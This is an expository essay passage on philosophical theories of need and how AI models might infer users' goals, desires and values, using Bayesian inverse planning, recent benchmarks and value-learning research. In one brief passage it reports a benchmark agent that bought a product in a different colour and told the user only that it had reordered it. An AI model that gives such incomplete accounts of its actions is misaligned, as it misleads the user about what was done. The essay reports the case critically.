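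Barry thought that every claim of need depends on a further end, while Wiggins thought that some do not. In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) calls the two sides instrumentalists and absolutists. He places Frankfurt with Barry among the instrumentalists, and himself with Wiggins and the philosopher Garrett Thomson among the absolutists.

Instrumentalists often argue that whenever someone needs something, it makes sense to ask what for. McLeod replies that absolutists can accept this. A plant needs water to stay alive, but staying alive is an outcome and not a goal of the plant's, since plants have no goals. It would need the water even if nobody cared whether it lived. McLeod therefore thinks the dispute is about whether a need would exist if there were no ends, goals or purposes at all. In *Needing and Necessity*, Fletcher mentions that newborn babies need nourishment though they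 don't yet have aims, which also counts against tying important needs to the aims of whoever has them.

Instrumentalists can deal with such cases, but their solutions have drawbacks. According to McLeod, Antony Flew held that the needs of people who are too incapacitated to want anything depend on what they would want if they were able. Per-Erik Liss held that a man who intends to starve himself to death doesn't need food. This is hard to believe. The man's need for food is exactly what makes his decision so grave, so the absolutists seem to be right at least about him.

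If every need depends on an end, and every end is something that somebody desires, then there are no non-volitional needs. Frankfurt can keep the category only if some ends, such as health, belong to a person whether or not she desires them. McLeod complains that instrumentalists tend not to make clear whether the ends they have in mind are mental.

Fletcher thinks it is a mistake to look for two meanings of "need". He thinks the word works like "must" and expresses what is necessary by some standard set by the context. A politician needs water, and she needs 2,383 delegates to win a nomination. The verb means the same thing in both cases, and only the standard differs. If water matters more because she would suffer harm without it, then harm is more fundamental than need. Fletcher uses this point against philosophers who want to base moral theory on needs. It also fits the suggestion in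 Brock's objection that harm explains why the important needs are important.

The distinction matters in practice when an assistant treats needs as evidence of goals. If a need depends on a goal, the assistant can infer the goal from the need. For example, if Ana needs the 6:40, there is probably somewhere she wants to be. This inference fails when a need depends only on an outcome. Ana's need for insulin doesn't show that she aims to stay healthy, because she would need it just as much if she were reckless. She almost certainly does want to stay healthy, but the evidence for that is whatever she has said or done about her health and the fact that nearly everyone wants to be healthy.

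The two kinds of need also call for different sources of evidence. McLeod and colleagues point out that people can know their desires by introspection, but not their needs. Ana is the best authority on why she wants the 6:40, but she could be sincerely wrong about how much insulin she needs at altitude, and her doctor may know better.

Thomson's view also gives a designer a reason to look beneath desires. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Philosophy of Need*, he distinguishes desires from the interests that motivate them. The food a person desires changes with her circumstances, but her interest in food does not. He bases fundamental needs on interests that nobody can escape. *Fundamental Needs* (2017) adds that it is never true that a person ought to have different needs. Ana's sister might reasonably say that Ana ought to want something better than an evening of videos, but it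 would make no sense to say that Ana ought not to need insulin.

### How much a need matters

The three categories don't rank needs by importance, so a designer has to measure importance in some other way, and Wiggins proposed several. The gravity of a need is how bad the harm would be if it went unmet, and its urgency is how soon someone must act to prevent that harm. A need is entrenched if nobody can easily modify it, and substitutable if something else would do. Wiggins calls a need vital when the harm is grave, the need is entrenched, and what the person needs has almost no substitutes.

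Ana's need for insulin is vital in this sense because her body won't start making its own, and nothing else on the packing list can replace it. Her need for the 6:40 train is much less grave, since the 7:10 might do. But tomorrow's train is more urgent than next month's trek, so an assistant that handled requests in order of urgency would deal with the train first. That does no harm if it still gets to the insulin before she leaves. If it mistook urgency for importance, it might spend its effort on train seats and never check the packing list.

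Wiggins also tried to define need precisely. Roughly, he holds that a person needs a thing if she has it in every realistically possible future in which she avoids harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds several faults with this definition. Someone stranded in the desert at nightfall, in shorts and a T-shirt, needs warm clothes. She also needs a campfire, and she needs a dune buggy to drive to safety. But she could avoid harm with any one of these and without the other two, so on Wiggins's account she needs none of them in particular, only something that will warm her or get her out.

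Another of Colton's examples is a painful but useful dental appointment tomorrow. A person can avoid harm tomorrow only by skipping the appointment, so Wiggins's account implies that she needs to skip it. This overlooks the later benefit. A system that judged Ana's evenings only by how she felt that evening would make the same mistake about the video app, whether the app did her more good or more harm over the week.

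Colton replaces the survey of possible futures with a comparison. To a first approximation, a person needs something if her life would be worse in a certain way without it than with it. Having it must, at least for a time, improve her life and bring it closer to some satisfactory level. Something that would only improve a life already above that level is not a need. Philosophers disagree about where this level is, and some set it as high as flourishing. Colton thinks that in ordinary speech it is roughly where we would say someone's life is going well.

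This is an analysis of what Colton calls welfare needs, which he distinguishes from goal needs, or needs for whatever serves a person's aims. This distinction cuts across Frankfurt's categories. An addict who is set on getting his drug has a goal need for it, but he has a welfare need for it only if having it would leave him better off, in the relevant way, than going without, a comparison that Frankfurt's criterion omits.

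Colton also gives a version for risks, because people need seat belts and vaccinations even though they may well escape harm without them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 4% chance that Ana's insulin will freeze or go missing on the trek, that this would do her 500 units of harm, and that carrying a spare supply takes 1 unit of effort. She would come home safely without opening the spare on 96 of every 100 treks, so she doesn't need it by Wiggins's account. But the spare prevents an expected 20 units of harm for 1 unit of effort, so Colton's version for risks can count it as a need, which is surely right.

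Colton's approach appeals to engineers because it relies on something a system could try to estimate, the difference between two predictions. That difference is easy to estimate for insulin. For the video app, the assistant would have to predict how Ana's week would go with and without the app, and it may have very little evidence to base those predictions on.

### Commitments that become needs

Frankfurt's remark about concocted needs assumes that people control the ends they set themselves. A painter needs canvas to paint, but on this view she doesn't need to be a painter. Fardell disagrees, arguing that some people have commitments that they did not choose, or that they chose freely but can no longer give up at will, and that these create what he calls personal needs. Someone who paints as a hobby could switch to something equally pleasant, but for someone committed to painting, nothing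 else would do as well.

Fardell requires such needs to be necessary for their own sake, independent of what the person currently believes about them, and not subject to her will. His main evidence is how commitments feel. People sometimes experience an action as something they must do, even though morality doesn't require it. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Fardell calls this practical necessity. It differs from an overwhelming urge because the person accepts that it has authority over her. He concedes that the feeling can be mistaken, and that people often start careers they aren't truly committed to and later give them up.

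This makes better sense of the violinist. If playing is a commitment of hers, she may need to play even during months when she has no desire to, which would explain why her friends said she needed to when she was depressed. It also explains why she seemed out of place beside the addict, who may see no authority in his craving. But unlike the need for insulin, hers exists only because of what matters to her. Frankfurt's first question, whether the need would outlast the desire, doesn't allow for this, because a commitment can outlast a desire and still belong to the person's will in a broader sense.

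Fardell holds that personal needs don't in themselves oblige anyone else to meet them, so a person can't make others pay for an expensive wish just by calling it a commitment. Personal needs concern what is good for a person from the standpoint of her own life, and he leaves questions of fair shares to other theories. An assistant already works for its user, so it has less reason to worry about inflated claims of need and more reason to worry about trading away something the user needs. Fardell denies that other goods can make up for an unmet personal need. A travel planner that added up comforts might choose a larger room with a better breakfast for the violinist, even though she can't practise there. It should ask her first, since only she is likely to know whether the violin is a commitment or a hobby.

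Frankfurt wrote about something close to this, which he called "volitional necessity," a term easily confused with his categories of need. It means a limit on what a person can bring himself to will. His model is Martin Luther, who declared, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther had the power to do otherwise but could not will it. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* applies the idea to an alcoholic who has stopped drinking and declares that he will stay sober today. If he still has a craving he can't get rid of, he has a constrained volitional need for a drink, and volitional necessity keeps him from taking one.

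## Inferring goals from needs that rest on a desire

Ana's need for a seat on the 6:40 rests on a desire, so her request is direct evidence that she has some goal and believes the 6:40 serves it. Her request also reveals something particular about her, because needs of this kind come with projects that not everyone has. The philosopher David Braybrooke calls these "adventitious" needs, in contrast to the "course-of-life" needs that nearly everyone shares (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

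But the request doesn't show which goal she has. This hardly matters while the train has seats, because booking one is right either way. If the train is full, the assistant needs to know what the seat was for before it can suggest an alternative.

### Working back from a request

Someone who wants to be in town by ten looks at the timetable and picks a train. Inverse planning reverses this, starting from what the person did and working back to the goals that could have led her to do it. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a Bayesian version in 2009 to explain how people understand one another's actions. Applied to requests, it uses the rule

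P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that Ana has a certain goal before she asks for anything. The assistant might estimate it from her diary or past trips. P(request | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that she would make this request if she had that goal. P(goal | request) is the posterior, the probability that she has the goal given that she made the request. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies prior by likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by their total so the results add up to 1.

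Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ana wants either to arrive by ten or to travel with a friend who will be on the 6:40. Arriving by ten has a prior of 0.7. Four trains would get her there in time, so if that is all she wants, the chance that she names the 6:40 is 0.25. Travelling with her friend has a prior of 0.3, and in that case she is certain to name the 6:40. Multiplying each prior by the chance that she names the 6:40 gives 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.475, gives posteriors of about 0.37 for arriving by ten and 0.63 for travelling with her friend. Travelling with her friend was the less likely goal before she asked, but it became the more likely one because she named that particular train.

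The figure of 0.25 assumes that the four trains suit her equally well. If they don't, the designer can calculate the likelihood with the same kind of formula that models people as usually, but not always, choosing the better option. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version in which a person is less likely to take an action the more inconvenient it is as a way to reach her goal. Suppose the early start makes the 6:40 one unit more inconvenient for Ana than each of the other trains, and β is 1. If she only wanted to arrive by ten, she would then name the 6:40 about 11% of the time, so the posterior for the friend rises to 0.80. In general, an inconvenient choice is stronger evidence of a special reason than a convenient one.

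### What to offer when the train is full

Suppose standard class on the 6:40 has sold out. A seat on the 7:10, which also arrives by ten, would probably suit Ana if she only cares about the time, but the chance of that is just 0.37. A first-class seat on the 6:40 would serve either goal but cost more. The assistant should tell her that standard class is full and offer her both options. If it booked the 7:10 without asking, it would more likely than not separate her from her friend. If it only told her that standard class was full, she would have to search for alternatives herself, and if it listed every train that day, she would have to pick out the two useful ones.

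*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) studied answers that include more information than was requested, using questions such as "Do you have iced tea?" In one example, the café has no iced tea but does have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A plain "no" would be true but not very helpful. The hypothesis was that people would mention an option that suits what the customer probably wants, such as the iced coffee, and leave out the others.

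An assistant that acts on its own guess about a substitute should at least tell the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a user's phone, includes an agent that set out to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler. It noticed that cream might be out of stock, bought the tumbler in "Rose Quartz", and told the user that it had reordered the tumbler, but didn't mention the colour. It assumed that the colour didn't matter to the user's goal. Another agent skipped an out-of-stock chicken dish as if that exact dish were the goal, although the user would have accepted a particular substitute.

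The assistant can find out much of what it needs without asking Ana. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates facts an assistant should look up from choices only the user can make. By this distinction, the assistant should check seats and fares itself and ask Ana only which option she prefers.

### When the user is wrong about the means

The likelihood depends on what Ana believes about the trains, even if she is wrong. Suppose she has an old timetable on which the 6:40 is the only train that arrives by ten. She would then name it whichever goal she had, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posteriors equal the priors, 0.7 and 0.3.

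If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that she has the old timetable, the likelihood that she would name the 6:40 if her goal is to arrive by ten is the average of 1 and 0.25, or 0.625. Arriving by ten is then the more likely goal again, with a probability of 0.59. The same calculation raises the probability that she has the old timetable from 0.5 to 0.68, because people with that timetable are more likely to name the 6:40. This gives the assistant a reason to mention the later trains even if the 6:40 has seats, since she may be getting up earlier than she needs to.

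An observer who ignores false beliefs can get a person's values badly wrong. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken one can for the other. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation.

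In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated people in mazes. They illustrate the problem with Alice, who would rather get her coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the mazes, some walkers failed to notice that they could walk through certain squares. One program assumed that every walker understood the maze, so it confidently inferred that such a walker preferred the goal she had usually reached. A second program inferred both what she understood and what she wanted. It identified the goal she really preferred, even though she had reached it in only one maze out of three.

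A hundred people who watched the same routes gave answers much closer to the second program's. So people account for what others fail to notice, at least in a maze with two goals and one kind of thing to overlook. An assistant faces a harder task, because Ana could be wrong about the timetable, the station, the date of the meeting or something its designer never thought of.

If the false belief is only about how to reach her goal, the assistant can tell Ana about the mistake and help her reach the same goal another way. But a false belief can also be the reason someone values a thing at all. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should serve what he wants or what he would want if he knew better.

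### Several goals, or one that nobody listed

The calculation so far assumes that Ana has exactly one of the two goals, but she may want both to arrive by ten and to travel with her friend. A designer can add this as a third possibility. With made-up priors of 0.6 for arriving by ten only, 0.2 for the friend only and 0.2 for both, the posteriors are about 0.27, 0.36 and 0.36. The probability that she wants to arrive by ten is then about 0.64, and the probability that she wants to travel with her friend is about 0.73. An assistant that considered only the friend might seat them together on an afternoon train. Suggesting that they both take the 7:10 would be better, because it would serve her in all three cases if the friend agreed.

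Ana can also compromise on some goals more than others. She may need to arrive by ten but only prefer to sit with a friend. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test for assistants that handle map and travel requests, makes this distinction by labelling each unstated need as a hard constraint or a soft preference. Ana also may not want a ticket yet. According to *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), people who ask whether something is possible may be planning for later, choosing among options or about to act. If she asks whether the 6:40 has seats, she isn't necessarily asking the assistant to book one.

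A goal missing from the list is a more serious problem. Perhaps Ana wants the 6:40 because it is the only train that takes bicycles. If nobody listed that goal, the assistant gives it no probability, however well it explains her request, and may be very confident in the wrong answer. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods of this kind typically consider only a finite set of candidate goals, or simple symbolic ones.

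Language models can make the list of candidate goals much longer. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that assigns probabilities to goals written in ordinary language. A language model simulates the user under each candidate goal, and the method raises the probability of goals that make the user's actual words likely. It adds and removes candidates as the conversation continues. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate likelihoods, but of people's actions rather than their words.

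Calculating the posterior exactly can be impossible when there are endless candidate goals and the system has to work out a plan for each. *MindZero* (2026) avoids this by training a model to produce likely goals and their probabilities directly. This takes less computation, but it would probably make mistakes harder to diagnose. In Ana's case, an engineer can see from the intermediate numbers that the assistant overestimated her interest in her friend or left out the old timetable, but a model that produces only the final probabilities doesn't provide those numbers.

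### Inferring values from other values

People care about far more than their behaviour can show. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. A music service can predict what someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but this method works poorly for situations unique to one person, and not at all for events that have never happened.

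His solution is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. The inference also works in reverse, from her getting the vaccine to her wanting to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value that a person places on an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

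Here r(o) is the value she places on the outcome for its own sake. Each Impact term covers another outcome xᵢ that she cares about, and measures how much better she expects things to go with respect to xᵢ if *o* happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam places no value on being vaccinated for its own sake, but avoiding the flu is worth 100 units to her and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 units to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

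A free volitional need is usually for something with no value of its own, like Miriam's vaccine. Ana values her seat on the 6:40 because of the meeting or the friend. If the assistant recorded only that she likes the 6:40, it might keep booking that train after her friend moved away. De Font-Reaulx, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticizes utility functions for leaving out such reasons.

His paper offers an argument and a formula but does not test a system that uses them. The argument is most convincing when it goes from ends to means, because someone who wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine has an obvious reason to want it. Going from means to ends is less certain. Miriam might get vaccinated because her employer requires it or because she visits her grandmother, so an observer has to weigh rival goals, as Ana's assistant does. De Font-Reaulx also rejects the view that human values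 are irreducibly complex, yet his examples of what people value include Liverpool scoring a goal. It is not obvious how anyone could have predicted that from a fan's other values, so an assistant would have to learn it by watching the fan or asking.

### How far up the chain to go

Most goals serve further goals. Ana may want to arrive by ten for a meeting, attend the meeting to win a contract, and win the contract to get promoted. An assistant that treats a seat on the train as her goal gives up when the train is full, while one that focuses on her promotion may answer a request for a ticket with career advice. Each further goal the assistant infers is another chance to be wrong. If each inference is right 80% of the time, three in a row will all be correct only about half the time. More distant goals are also vaguer, so almost any action could count as serving them.

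A sensible rule is to infer only as many of the goals behind a request as the problem requires. If the 6:40 train has seats, the assistant can book one. If it is full, the arrival time and the friend matter. If no trains are running, it helps to know about the meeting, since Ana might be able to join by video. The assistant doesn't need to know why she wants a promotion in any of these cases.

The rule has an exception when the request looks like a poor way to achieve any likely goal. Help-desk staff often see this when a caller asks how to complete the last step of a complicated workaround, although a much easier method would have solved the original problem. It is then worth finding out what the caller is trying to do, even if the literal question is easy to answer.

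### How well systems detect unstated needs

Several tests from 2026 measure whether AI systems notice needs that users leave unsaid. *AURA* (2026) used 100 questions that hide what the user wants to know. For example, someone who asks where a thing is may want to know whether it's available. On a scale from 0 to 1, literal answers scored 0.22 for covering the hidden need. An agent with no separate step for inferring intent scored 0.73, and one with that step scored 0.80, so most of the improvement over literal answers came without it. The step's benefit also depended on giving the system a few examples. In a further comparison without them, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

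Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. A good assistant would also switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each of them might hear only half of it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios and an average of 73% of the requirements per scenario. These figures understate how well assistants handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and did not let the models ask questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Models often failed because they acted without first checking things they could have looked up, such as the user's calendar.

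An assistant that listens in on a conversation also has to decide whether to speak. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PASK*, using 3,936 turns from transcripts of 100 real sessions. About 42% of the turns contained an unstated need. On those turns, existing models scored between 18.8% and 83.3%. Many low scorers were good at staying silent. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, correctly handled 93.4% of the turns without a need but only 38.9% of the turns with one. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on turns with a need but interrupted unnecessarily on more than a fifth of the others. In 100 typical turns, it would help with about 35 of 42 needs and interrupt unnecessarily about 13 times.

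A model that Xie and colleagues trained for the task was more balanced, scoring 83.1% on turns with a need and 85.2% on turns without one. They compared it mainly with small or fast models released in 2025, because an assistant must respond within seconds in a live conversation. The results are therefore little evidence of what the strongest current models could do with more time.

### From many small actions to a motive

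These tests mostly concern needs close to a particular request or remark. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer broader motives from days of ordinary computer use. Their system takes screenshots, which language models turn into factual observations, for example that a user keeps rewriting a chatbot's drafts in her own style. A model then groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive to explain each group. One observation can support several motives. The system repeats this across days to find recurring motives, but it stops at three layers, counting the observations as the first, because too many layers could make the conclusions too abstract.

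In the first evaluation, nine participants gave 174 ratings to statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some statements came from the new system and the rest from an existing one that mainly records facts and preferences. Participants found the new statements much more revealing of who they were (an average of 1.17 against −0.37). They rated the new statements somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), but this difference was not statistically significant. With nine participants, a real loss of accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

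The second evaluation tested whether the inferred motives help an assistant. Twelve other participants let the system observe them for at least four days. It then proposed actions for 35 of their tasks. Half of the actions were guided by the motives and half only by facts about the task. For a student writing a report, for example, the version that used only task facts offered an outline. The motive-guided version had inferred that she switched to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks.

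Participants rated 140 proposals from 1 to 7 on how useful each would be immediately and how well it addressed their underlying personal needs related to the task. The motive-guided proposals scored 4.60 for underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others, and both kinds scored 4.87 for usefulness. So in this small group, attending to deeper goals did not make the proposals less useful for the task. But participants interpreted "underlying needs" for themselves, and they were mostly rating proposals they had not tried. When the system carried out a sample of the actions, it completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality between "somewhat poorly" and neutral.

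Most of these needs appear to be volitional in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they depend on something the person wants. The student needs small steps and planned breaks because she wants to finish her report. The system therefore mostly finds goals a step or two above the task, and it can get them wrong. It observed one participant only during her spring break, and she said that several of its conclusions described who she was that week. It treated another participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, and he briefly wondered whether he had a problem.

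A user may reject an inferred goal because the inference is wrong, or because it is right and she dislikes what it reveals. Suppose the assistant concludes that Ana takes early trains to impress her boss, and she denies it. The assistant can't easily tell whether she is right, but it usually doesn't have to. A free volitional need matters only as much as the desire behind it, so if Ana doesn't have the desire, or is willing to give it up, the assistant has no reason to keep serving the need. This reasoning fails if she rejects a desire but cannot get rid of it, as may be true of her wish to watch videos.

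## Reading goals when a desire has a hold on the user

Suppose Ana opens her video app on 26 evenings out of 30. If she could easily stop wanting to, an assistant could reasonably infer that watching videos is one of her goals. But if she can't get rid of the desire, her need for the app is a constrained volitional need, and her frequent use shows how strong the desire is but not whether she is glad to act on it.

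### Wanting not to want something

Frankfurt described this sort of conflict in 1971. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. An addict who wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him to act, however, has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

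Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. As a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, he acts on one of his own desires either way, so it isn't enough to ask whether he did something he wanted. The willing addict is just as unable to stop but is delighted with his condition. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. Counting doses alone would not distinguish the three, even though taking the drug defeats a goal of the unwilling addict and fulfils one of the willing addict's.

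*Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends Frankfurt's view that only the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug. According to the essay, neither addict controls what he does, but their actions express who they are to different degrees. The same difference affects what an assistant can infer about a user's goals, even though the assistant has no need to assign blame.

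Both men have a constrained volitional need for the drug, so classifying a need this way doesn't show whether it serves a goal. A designer who finds that a user can't give up a desire should also ask whether the user wants that desire to move her to act, as the violinist who can't stop wanting to play would say she does.

A person can also want something without enjoying it. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain. Wanting is close to craving, and liking is close to finding something pleasant. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Ana might therefore crave the next video but hardly enjoy it. Sotala conjectures that a system learning human values should pay more attention to liking, because wanting without liking looks more like a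 compulsion than a value. Paying attention to liking doesn't replace Frankfurt's question, however, since an unwilling addict may still enjoy the drug.

Choices can mislead an observer even without a craving. In a test Sotala describes, children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray of five. A system that learned only from which tray they received would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

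### Two explanations of the same evenings

A made-up calculation shows the difficulty. Let the chance that Ana opens the app on a given occasion be

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b)))

where u is what opening the app is worth to her and b is the pull it has on her apart from that worth. This is the usual model of choice with β at 1 and with leaving the app closed worth 0, plus an extra term for the pull.

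Suppose Ana is simply keen on the app, so u is 2 and b is 0. She then opens it 88% of the time. Now suppose she is hooked. The app leaves her slightly worse off, but she feels a strong urge to open it, so u is −1 and b is 3. The sum is again 2, so she still opens it 88% of the time. If the assistant initially assigns equal probability to the two explanations, it will still do so after a thousand evenings, because both predict every evening equally well.

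If the pull is absent at noon (b = 0), Ana's choices then could help distinguish whether she is keen or hooked. She opens the app at noon 88% of the time if she is keen and 27% of the time if she is hooked. If she leaves it closed one noon, the probability that she is hooked rises from 50% to 86%, and if she does so a second time, it rises to 97%.

This works only if the app is worth as much to her at noon as in the evening. Perhaps it never has any pull on her, but she has work to do at noon, so opening it is worth 2 in the evening and −1 at noon. Those values also predict 88% and 27%. The assistant can avoid this problem by asking her at noon whether she wants the app available that evening, since her answer will then be about the evening.

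It still has to assume that nothing distorts her judgement at noon. Suppose Ana grew up in a family that thought idle amusement shameful, and she still feels that guilt during the day. The app is worth 2 to her all day, and guilt adds a pull of −3 at noon and 0 in the evening. The predictions are again 88% in the evening and 27% at noon, but on this explanation guilt distorts her noon choices, while she chooses freely in the evening.

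### What behaviour alone cannot settle

This problem is much more general than the example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

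When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, Ana values nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, she values exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she values the opposite and is as bad at getting it as she was good at getting what she valued in the original. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' coffee lover who picks tea every time is an example of such a counterpart.

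They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument isn't a proof, so someone could still find a short, sensible theory of human error. But the formal result already shows that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their reverse.

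People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

There is some disagreement about how many such assumptions a system would need. When Armstrong presented the argument on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied that he had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to rule out the reversed values. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but said a huge number of others would remain. Another reader proposed assuming that people do much better than chance at getting what they value. Someone pointed out that this natural assumption could backfire. If people are unwittingly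 making the future worse than random actions would, a system that relied on the assumption would infer that they want the worse future.

But Ana's assistant only needs to know roughly what one app is worth to her, not all of her values, and a few modest assumptions would help a lot. The designer might assume that Ana usually does better than chance at getting what she values, that the app is worth about the same to her from one evening to the next, that it tempts her less when her phone is in another room, and that what she says about her desires is some evidence of what they are. Any of these assumptions could be false, so the designer should write them down where other people can challenge them.

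### Assuming a particular weakness

The earliest programs for this problem assumed that people err in a specific way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system might predict his actions very well without learning what he values. The paper models this kind of error with hyperbolic discounting, in which, for example, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

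In simulations by Evans and colleagues, a walker who doesn't foresee temptation takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. A walker who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour suggests that she doesn't simply like doughnuts best, since someone who did would have gone straight to the nearest shop. The researchers also showed their program a walker who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a program that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When 120 people rated explanations for the two routes, they also favoured giving in to temptation for the short route and avoiding it for the long one, but they had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips.

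More recent work covers other weaknesses. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what a driver tends to pay attention to from her actions, and test the method on artificial drivers in recorded traffic scenes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still learning to act well, so her early choices are poor evidence of what she wants. They prove that some methods will work in this situation, but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

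*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who look only a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others. The method was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On episodes not used in training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, against 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, against 62.9%. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better model of how people plan, not from a different estimate of what they want. Better prediction wouldn't show that the inferred reward was right anyway, as keen Ana and hooked Ana illustrate. The correlation between the inferred foresight and participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsive action is more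 encouraging, because those reports come from outside the task.

### When more use means less benefit

Companies that run video and social media apps have far more data than these experiments, and mostly use it to increase engagement, such as time spent watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a company does this because it sincerely wants to benefit its users. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

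In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video there is a chance p that it grips the impulsive side, in which case she watches another without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to go on. After each video there is a chance q that the reflective side still wants more, and until it has had enough, each video is worth v to it on average. Every video also uses up time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. If she uses the app at all, then on average

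videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The extra videos give her nothing, and each one reduces her net benefit by W. Her reflective side foresees this on average, so she stays away from the app if the net benefit would be negative.

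Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. Ana then wants to watch five videos.

| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

If the company instead found videos that kept her reflective side interested for longer, with q at 0.9 and p at 0, she would also watch ten videos, and her net benefit would be 10. The company therefore can't tell the best outcome from the worst by the length of her sessions. If p rose above its value in the last row, she would give up the app. As p increased, the company would see her use climb steadily and then fall to nothing. This may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

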